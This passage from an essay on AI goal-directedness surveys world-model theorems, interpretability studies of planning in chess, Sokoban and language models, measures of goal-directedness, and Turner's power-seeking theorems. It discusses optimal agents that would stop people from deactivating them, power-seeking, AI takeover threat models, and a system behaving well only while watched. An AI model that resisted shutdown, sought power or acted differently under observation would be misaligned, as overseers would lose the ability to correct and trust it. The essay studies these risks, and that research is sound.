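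In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a version of the first half of Gillen's claim. They consider a world with finitely many states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent can observe the whole state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. It receives a goal, such as reaching a certain state, reaching several in order, or completing either of two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

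The theorem assumes only that the agent is competent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy, where δ is the failure rate. If the best policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The proof does not require the agent to have consistent preferences or any particular kind of network.

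To recover the world model, Richens and colleagues offer the agent a choice of bets. Say we want to know P, the probability that pressing a certain button opens a door. The agent must press the button 100 times, returning to it after each press. It can pursue either the goal that the door opens at most r times or the goal that it opens more than r times. Its first action reveals which goal it has chosen, so nobody has to carry out the 100 presses. At r = 0, the second goal is the better bet unless the door almost never opens. As we raise r, a perfect agent switches to the first goal when r reaches the median number of openings. If P is 0.3, the agent switches at r = 30, from which we can infer that P lies between about 0.297 and 0.307. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the world.

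An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but not by too much. The theorem limits the error in the recovered probability to

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. The bound is nearly the same for an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate, but on goals with a thousand subgoals. Even an agent that usually fails at long goals must therefore have an accurate model. The guarantee is weak for very rare events and does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be perfect at one-step goals even though its policy reveals nothing about P.

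They also tried the method in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, with agents that failed completely at some goals and so broke the assumption. The average error was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to worlds the agent sees only in part. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) derives a partial model from competence over a range of tasks, again provided the tasks take several steps.

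In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that P can be calculated from its policy. The result holds whatever is inside the agent, so it also holds for an astronomically long table with a row for every goal and every history. Anyone could calculate P by looking up the right rows, yet nothing in the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues state that they have proved that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. A world model also does not supply a goal. The agent in the theorem takes whatever goal somebody gives it, much like the question-answering system in Christiano's reply to Soares.

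### Planning inside game-playing networks

To find out whether a trained network plans, researchers have to examine its internal workings. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the researchers examined the network alone, which takes in the board once and outputs a move. They picked about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, each with a single best line of play.

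In one experiment, the researchers ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its internal activity for one square with activity from a slightly altered board. They were most interested in the square the player would move a piece to after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activity for that square in a middle layer typically lowered the probability of the right move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the ordinary squares was equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to predict the later move's destination. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random parameters.

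This is good evidence of look-ahead, but only on puzzles chosen because they seemed to need it. Leela's developers had also trained the network to match the choices of a search program, which may have favoured look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives, as a planner must. Cruz (2025) later reported in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

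In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went further with Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Their agent was "model-free", meaning its designers had not built in a model of the game. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

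Probes could read from the network which way the agent would next enter each square and which way it would push each box. Together these predictions formed routes, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route turned out to be blocked, the agent often replaced it with a longer one. The plans also improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the team built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's activity to favour the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random alterations. Redirecting a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases. So a network can learn to plan without anyone designing a planner. Bush and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether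 a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

A network may also compute a good plan and then not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers had the winning move but the final output was different. Look-ahead was working in these positions, but the later layers had shifted towards safer play, typically replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. In nearly half of the puzzles, the discarded line ended in checkmate. When the researchers pushed the network's activity away from this bias towards safety, it recovered the winning move in 71.7 per cent of cases. Leela has at least part of a planner, but learned habits can override its output.

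### Planning in language models

The evidence for language models is more mixed, and most of it concerns very short plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for hidden planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must also shape the words leading up to it. They gave models in the Qwen-3 family the beginning of a sentence about someone who handles financial records. A model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. The smallest models always chose "a", while the one with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right. When they switched off that model's internal features for "accountant", it became less likely to write "an", so its representation of the later word was influencing the earlier one.

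Rhyming verse requires a longer plan. Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, chose "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" and then wrote the next line to end on it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, got a similar result across three model families. Their probes could detect the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, increasingly well in larger models. But a second test showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information to produce the rhyme, so probes alone would have led them to credit many models with plans the models weren't using.

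*What's the plan?* (2026) attributes planning to models more readily. It reports implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because altering their activity changed both the final word and the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen also found more planning in their models when they pushed them towards a chosen word. Such experiments show that a model can use a plan somebody gives it, but not that it makes plans unprompted. These studies cover only plans that a model does not write down. An agent that writes out its options before acting can plan in text, even if it does no planning within a single pass through its network.

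### From a world model to a planner

An agent that is broadly competent at multi-step goals must have the information in a world model, but the theorem allows it to hold that information in a table. Real networks are far too small for such a table. A network that handles many goals and many interacting obstacles has to store what it knows compactly and compute at least some of its responses when it needs them. In Sokoban this computation turned out to be planning, and the same pressure probably acts on other networks that face similar problems. No one has yet proved that planning is unavoidable, and where obstacles rarely interact, a modest set of rules may work just as well.

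The case that the system must contain an evaluator that ranks all outcomes on one scale and always determines what the system does is even weaker. An agent can be good at achieving many goals that others give it without having its own ranking of outcomes. So broad capability is a reason to expect a world model and to look for a planner, but it doesn't show that the system is an explicit maximizer.

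The absence of a planner would not make a system safe, as the red-seeking lander illustrates, but it would probably limit the obstacles the system could overcome. An agent with only learned responses will tend to fail when an obstacle requires a combination of steps unlike anything in its training, and a person who intervenes in an unfamiliar way may be such an obstacle. A planner with a good enough world model, like Omohundro's chess robot, could find a way round that person.

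## How goal-directedness comes in degrees and how it is measured

Two systems that are equally good at planning around obstacles can still pursue goals very differently. They may differ in how far ahead they plan, from ten seconds to ten years, and in whether they drop a goal when a task ends or carry it into everything else they do. Asking whether an AI is goal-directed is therefore not very useful unless we also ask to what degree and in what respects.

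### Dimensions that vary separately

Richard Ngo drew up a list of such respects in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), a year before his conversation with Yudkowsky. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) He named six traits and treated each as a matter of degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
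- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among them by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: its parts work together on the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. A chess program plans and compares outcomes but has no self-awareness. A large company plans on a big scale, but its departments often work against each other.

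Ngo's list mixes what happens inside a system with how it behaves. Behaviour alone can vary in at least five ways. For example, an AI that runs a warehouse and has to get parcels out on time may be more or less robust to obstacles. It may keep working through a late lorry but not a strike, through both, or even after a manager tells it to stop. Its range of situations may cover this one warehouse, any warehouse, or any kind of business. Its time horizon may be today's parcels or next year's. Its consistency across contexts depends on whether it still aims for punctual parcels when someone rewords the instructions or runs a second copy. Finally, it may or may not have preferences about the world outside the task, such as who runs the company after its shift.

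Existing systems can have some of these properties without the others. A strong chess program overcomes almost any obstacle on the board, but its range is a single game and it has no goals outside that game. The key-collecting agent could navigate new mazes, but keys were the only thing it pursued consistently. Soares's argument about long tasks is a reason to expect robustness, range and a long horizon, but a much weaker reason to expect goals that extend beyond the task.

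### A goal with an engine, or a tangle of heuristics

Two systems that behave alike on all five dimensions may still differ inside. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system divides neatly into a goal and an engine that works out how to achieve goals. In a messy system, the pursuit of a goal emerges from a tangle of heuristics, and no separate part of the system is the goal.

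The difference between clean and messy systems matters most when someone tries to change a system's goal. In principle, one could replace a clean system's goal without changing its skills, and it would pursue the new goal as competently as the old one. This separation is also why a slightly wrong goal is so worrying in a clean system, which would use all its competence to pursue it. In a messy system, the skills and the goal developed together. Someone who wants the warehouse AI to care about safety more than speed might have to alter thousands of habits, some of which would still favour speed. The new behaviour would probably be clumsier at first.

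Real networks seem to lie somewhere in between. The Sokoban agent's redirectable routes are what we would expect of an engine, while Leela's tendency to discard winning sacrifices looks more like a tangle. People are fairly messy too, yet they run companies and win wars, so messiness alone doesn't make a system harmless. It does make behaviour in new situations harder to predict from a single goal, and the first of the two main measures is meant to capture this predictability.

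### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to the left or to the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. How much does it help, in predicting the mouse, to assume that it wants cheese? The assumption has to leave room for mistakes, or only perfect agents would count as having goals. So MacDermott and colleagues give the cheese a utility U of +1 and its absence −1, and suppose that the mouse takes each action a with probability

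p(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The number β stands for how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese almost every time. Of all the policies that get the cheese equally often, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its success rate. MEG is the improvement over a blind guess, using whichever β predicts best:

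MEG = max over β of E[ log p(a) − log(1/n) ],

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the mouse really does.

The best β here is log 2, which predicts that the mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log-probability of its moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50. Giving each move a probability of ½ yields log ½, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions, while one that gets it 60 per cent of the time scores only 0.02, because its moves are close to random. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure picks up any systematic relation to the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could add a minus sign in such cases.

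Scores add up across decisions, so a longer task allows a higher maximum. The total is best read as an amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal, as an experiment in a simulated grid shows. The agent had to reach a goal square while wind pushed it towards a cliff. When the researchers mixed random moves into a good policy, MEG fell towards zero, as it should. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area and measured a policy that was perfect for the larger area, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they had an algorithm search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were its goal.

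MacDermott and colleagues also considered an agent whose actions today can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. They proved that if such an agent is goal-directed towards something next week, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state. An observer can therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting years. After only a day, though, the observer may not be able to tell whether tomorrow's state is the agent's goal or just a step towards it.

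The main weakness is that somebody has to choose what the goal might be about. If we allow utility functions over the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the same problem we saw with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text output would tell us little. If we leave out what the agent actually pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. A score also applies only to the situations where it was measured. In mazes with few keys, the hypothesis that the agent wants to open chests would have predicted the key-collecting agent's behavior well.

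### How fully a system uses its abilities

MEG rises with skill, because a clumsy mouse is hard to tell from an indifferent one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the two. Their measure compares what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved had it made full use of its own abilities:

goal-directedness = (achieved − random) / (attainable − random).

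Suppose random behaviour earns 2 points on a task, and an agent that could earn 10 earns 8. Its goal-directedness score is (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75. A much more capable agent that could earn 50 but earns only 30 scores 28/48, or about 0.58, even though it earns far more points. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than random behaviour, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow.

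Finding out what is attainable is hard. The team, which included Rohin Shah, used tasks that break down into smaller ones in Blocksworld, a simulated environment where a model measures and stacks blocks by typing commands. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and measurements were noisy. A single reading of an 8-centimetre block was typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 readings would reduce this to 0.2. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated which tower the model would have chosen if it had estimated every block with similar errors, and compared this with the tower it built.

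"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score for goal-directedness, but most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when finding a block's height was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take them. Context length did not explain the drop in measurements.

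The goal-directedness score also differed from ordinary performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a configuration when that was the only task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. In that larger task, a fifth of the model's actions were replaced with random ones, and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted the model. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still got very high goal-directedness scores because they executed their plans about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of each model. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better but still fell well short of what it could have achieved.

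A lack of motivation may not explain all of this. A model might fail to see how the small tasks fit together, although, judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right idea. Developers may also have trained them to keep answers short and finish promptly, in which case a model that stops measuring early is pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues measured only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, not of any goals a model may have of its own. Companies have since trained agents to be more persistent, so the results are also a poor guide to 2026 systems.

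A high score on this measure does not by itself show that an agent is dangerous. A thermostat that does all it can to keep a room at 20 degrees would get the top score. Assessing the danger also requires considering the agent's abilities and the dimensions the measure leaves out, especially the range of situations in which the agent pursues its goal and how much it cares about things outside its task.

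### Is goal-directedness objective?

Both measures depend on choices the measurer makes. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

The same behaviour can fit goals described at different levels of detail. A mouse that comes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and we may not know whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and many matches will look the same in either case. Any list of candidate goals leaves out others that fit the behaviour equally well.

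They also raise a problem with settings that contain more than one agent. MacDermott and colleagues treat everything around the agent as a fixed mechanism. But if two mice compete for the cheese and one runs the wrong way, the other has to work out whether this is a bluff, which depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Methods for analysing such situations exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially. An AI that deals with people and other AIs is always in this kind of situation.

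Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less convincing. They object that the definition is too permissive because, where there is no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random is as good at pursuing cheese as any other. But MEG is zero for every mouse in that setting, as they acknowledge in a footnote, and that score seems right.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't settle the matter either, because the same goal may take a different form in every network and part of it may lie outside the network, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw parameters which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing in general, since the studies of planning probed networks'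 activity rather than their raw parameters.

The objection shows that we can't say how goal-directed a system is until someone specifies a goal and a set of situations. It doesn't show that the answer is a matter of taste. A car's speed also depends on what we measure it against, but everyone can agree on the number once we choose the road. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures may be useful if people state their assumptions. They would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, looking for persistence and other signs of goal-directedness without first deciding what the goal is. This approach is appealing for safety because an overseer mostly needs to know what an AI will do when someone gets in its way.

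### Consistent and inconsistent failures

Another way to study degrees of goal-directedness is to ask whether a system's mistakes all point in the same direction. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed a "hot mess" theory that more intelligent things behave less coherently. His evidence was a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* found his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions. The survey also used "coherence" to cover both how well a single goal explains an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermines itself. A thermostat does better than Google on the first measure largely because it does so few things.

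Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study on which Sohl-Dickstein also worked, measured the errors of AI models directly. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average is right, so all of its error is variance. A model that alternates between 7 and 9 averages 8, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 1. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.2 for the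 third. For multiple-choice questions, they used an equivalent formula for probabilities. Pursuit of a wrong goal should show up as bias, and confusion as variance.

Their clearest finding is that variance made up a larger share of models' errors when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the long attempts were much less consistent. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but an agent can't average over its attempts once it has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

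The results for model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go before they learned to get there reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI may fail in ways that look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they noted that a system trained on a badly chosen objective may still pursue it consistently.

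*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a reply posted within days by RobertM, argues that the study's "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the study's definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent, while an excellent model whose few errors are random is very incoherent. RobertM also thought the results leaned instead toward larger models being less incoherent. For Gemma 3, another family of models, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. He added that the small networks in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they couldn't do the task, so their bias isn't evidence about whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

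The researchers conceded part of this. In the discussion of the critique, one wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for superintelligence. Their revised summary describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and calls the finding about length their most robust. Another researcher defended the approach, arguing that AI companies work hard to make errors rarer but hardly at all on whether the remaining errors are consistent, so it is worth finding out whether they are.

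Even the finding that longer attempts give more scattered answers has another possible explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can, so the scatter could come from the questions, whatever model was answering them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. Also, in some games the best strategy is random, so a good poker player who bluffs unpredictably would look incoherent to anyone who recorded only the bets.

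A commenter on RobertM's post gave what may be the best case for the study. He argued that an AI with a powerful general engine attached to a wrong goal would know the best way to reach that goal and have little reason to vary, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against such a system, though he called it extremely weak. The evidence is weaker still against a system that behaves well during tests because it expects to be watched, since its bias would appear only later. In the Hugging Face attack, contrary to the general pattern, hundreds of agents failed in much the same way on a long task.

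### From useful to dangerous

People often argue that AI will be goal-directed because goal-directed AI is useful, and that goal-directed AI is dangerous because it will try to control whatever affects its goal. Katja Grace of AI Impacts objected in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" means existential risk) that "goal-directed" may mean something different in each half of this argument. A utility maximizer has a reason to take every worthwhile opportunity to advance its goal, so it has a use for almost any resource. But a system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so.

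Grace imagines a "pseudo-agent" that reliably tidies a house using a huge number of reflexes, each of which produces a certain movement in a certain situation. It would be useful but have no tendency to look for strange new ways of making houses tidy or to make itself more consistent. She places thermostats and ideal maximizers at opposite ends of a spectrum, and doubts that customers will always pay for systems at the maximizer end, particularly if those systems are hard to control.

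The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist questioned another part of the classic picture in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022). In that picture, an AGI has a single final goal, never changes it if left alone, and uses all its other abilities to pursue it. He calls such a system a "wrapper-mind", because the goal is wrapped around everything else. People are intelligent without being wrapper-minds. They take up new projects, reconsider what they care about and sometimes change their minds. If general intelligence doesn't require a fixed goal in humans, anyone who claims that it would in machines needs a further argument.

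Both objections succeed against the claim that usefulness by itself leads to a single-minded maximizer. The reply is that an AI can fall far short of a maximizer and still be dangerous. In the same discussion of the Hot Mess study, one commenter agreed that an advanced AI might be quite incoherent, but compared humanity to an ant colony next to something far more capable. The ants' wishes will soon stop mattering, whether or not their neighbour has one overarching goal. Another commenter pointed out that the more intelligent of two agents may be less coherent and still be able to disempower the other. Google, for example, is probably less unified than when it had ten employees, but it is far more powerful. Grace's spectrum is compatible with this reply, since she grants that humans, though well short of the ideal maximizer, are already enough like one to be alarming.

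But a capable agent endangers ants only if it also does something that affects the anthill and has too little regard for the ants. So the reply works only if we can say which dimensions of goal-directedness matter and whether making AI more useful increases them. Customers will clearly pay for AI that can overcome obstacles and work in a wide range of situations, and often for AI that can pursue long-term goals. They have less reason to pay for an AI that pursues the same target in every job, and none to pay for one whose goals include who runs the company after its work is done. If AI develops either of these last two properties, it will have to be as a side effect of training.

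How much this reassures us depends on the harm. Persistence and a wide range of skills were enough for the break-in at Hugging Face. A lasting seizure of power would take much more, because a system would have to keep compatible aims for months, across many situations and probably many copies. Goals that end with each task make that harder, unless people keep assigning the same task.

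## Power-seeking without optimality: the retargetability theorem

Omohundro and Bostrom supported the instrumental convergence thesis with examples and informal reasoning. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his co-authors later proved theorems about it, first for agents that always make the best possible choice, and then for a much wider class, including agents that choose badly or at random.

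### Measuring power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov decision processes with finitely many visible states, the kind of model Richens and colleagues also used. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at each step it spends there. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy maximizes the total discounted reward.

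Turner and colleagues hold the world fixed and ask what optimal policies do as the reward function varies. One of their examples uses Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze. At a junction, going left leads to a ghost, which ends the game, and going right leads to a corridor with a cherry at one exit and an apple at the other. Pac-Man stays permanently at whichever of the three he reaches. The game's usual scoring is ignored, so a reward function may assign the highest reward to any of the three, including death.

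Power, on their definition, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power because it helps with most goals, and physical restraint takes power away because it hinders most of them. In the model, the highest discounted reward available from a state measures how well an agent there can achieve one particular goal. Power is an adjusted average of this over many reward functions:

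POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ].

Here V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can collect under the reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't control that first reward. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

Suppose we draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. After the ghost catches Pac-Man, he collects the same reward R forever, which adds up to R/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first R and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R, which is ½ on average. In the corridor, he can head for whichever fruit has the higher reward, and the larger of two random draws averages ⅔. So the corridor gives him more power than death does. With 99 fruits within reach, his power would be 0.99. An action seeks power, in this sense,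 if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does, so going right seeks power compared with going left.

The measure assumes that the agent knows the best policy for every reward function. By that standard, anyone has the power to win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore describe a variant that counts only what the agent can achieve with the policies it knows. In their example, a world has an astronomical number of actions and two branches. The left branch leads to two final states, both easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action, and all the other actions lead to the third. With random rewards, the right branch gives more power on the original measure (¾ against ⅔). But an agent that has not found the two rare actions can reach only one final state there, which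 is worth ½ on average. That agent has more usable power if it goes left.

### Why most reward functions favour survival

The figures ½ and ⅔ depend on how we draw the rewards. If we drew only reward functions that assign death the highest reward, death would give the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by comparing each reward function with its variants, which are made by permuting which state has which reward. The set of all these variants is the function's orbit. In their sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if it is true for at least half of the variants in every orbit.

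For any reward function that makes the ghost the best outcome, swapping the rewards of the ghost and the cherry gives a variant that makes it best to go right at the junction. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so the variants that favour going left can't outnumber those that favour going right.

The same reasoning works whenever the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another. That is, if we relabel some states, the agent can do everything after the first action that it could have done after the second. If the agent has no other route to those states, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. For example, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase straight away, because smashing it removes options and adds none.

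Such exact copies are rare in complicated worlds, so Turner and colleagues proved a further result for agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so only where the agent ends up matters. If it could stay in any of several states, then for most reward functions it will not settle in any particular one. A robot that could idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay there forever, though it may well pass through. But models usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so the agent can avoid staying there only by never entering it. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could.

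An optimal agent does not always take the action that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues prove this with a small example, and a house search can reproduce its numbers. A buyer can go straight to a town with two houses for sale, or go first to a village with one house for sale and a road on to the town. The village gives more power (¾ against ⅔) because all three houses are within reach from there. But going there is best only if the village house is the best of the three, which is true for one buyer in three. The other two-thirds do better going straight to the town, because stopping at the village only delays them.

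These results apply only to optimal agents that can see the whole state of a finite world. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in the real world seldom see everything that matters. They also say they do not yet understand when seeking power, in their sense, takes power from others. For example, Pac-Man keeps his options open by going right, without reducing any other player's options.

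### Replacing optimality with retargetability

The argument at the junction makes little use of optimality. It requires only that swapping two numbers redirects the agent from the ghost to a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) build a more general theorem on this observation in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

They consider any rule that takes a parameter θ and returns the probability of bringing about each outcome. The parameter might be a utility function, the reward function that developers use in training, or the position of a dial. We divide the outcomes into two sets, A and B. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only the ghost and B contains the cherry and the apple. The orbit of θ consists of all the variants we get by permuting its entries. The rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for every orbit, there are n permutations that meet three conditions:

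- Each permutation turns every variant that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.
- The new variants are all settings that the parameter is allowed to take.
- Two different permutations never produce the same variant, even if they start from different ones.

The theorem states that, if a rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit

(number of variants that make B more likely) ≥ n × (number of variants that make A more likely).

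Suppose Pac-Man's utility function assigns 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Reordering these values gives the six variants in its orbit. A maximizer picks the outcome worth 10. A satisficer, which accepts any option that meets a set threshold, chooses with equal probability among the outcomes worth at least 5.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer picks | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
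| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | ½ |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | ½ |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | ½ |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | ½ |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | 1 |

The maximizer dies in the first two variants and survives in the other four. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's in the first two variants gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping it with the apple's gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four variants are all different, and the maximizer survives in each. The rule is therefore two-fold retargetable, so the theorem guarantees that the maximizer survives in at least twice as many variants as it dies in.

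The general proof follows the same steps. Let k be the number of variants in an orbit that make A more likely. By the first two conditions, each permutation turns these k variants into allowed variants that make B more likely. They remain k different variants because any permutation can be undone. The n permutations produce n such groups, and by the third condition the groups do not overlap. The orbit therefore contains at least n × k variants that make B more likely.

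Without the third condition, the proof could count the same variant more than once. Turner and Tadepalli construct a rule for which this happens. The values are now 1, 2 and 3, and the rule picks the ghost when the ghost, cherry and apple have the values (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1). In the other three variants it picks a fruit. Each of the three deadly variants has two swaps that save Pac-Man, but these six swaps lead to only three different variants, each reached twice. The orbit therefore splits three to three, not two to one in favor of survival.

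The maximum n depends on how many more outcomes B contains. For example, if going right leads to 500 times as many final outcomes as going left, going right is optimal for at least 500 times as many variants. Turner and colleagues conjectured this for optimal agents, and the later work proves it.

The satisficer shows that the theorem does not count ties. Of the six variants, it favours survival in two, is indifferent in four and never favours the ghost. The inequality holds because two is at least twice zero. The caption of Turner and Tadepalli's table for this example overstates the result. It says that every rule shown strictly favours survival in two-thirds of the variants, but their figures for the satisficer give one-third.

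### Which rules the theorem covers

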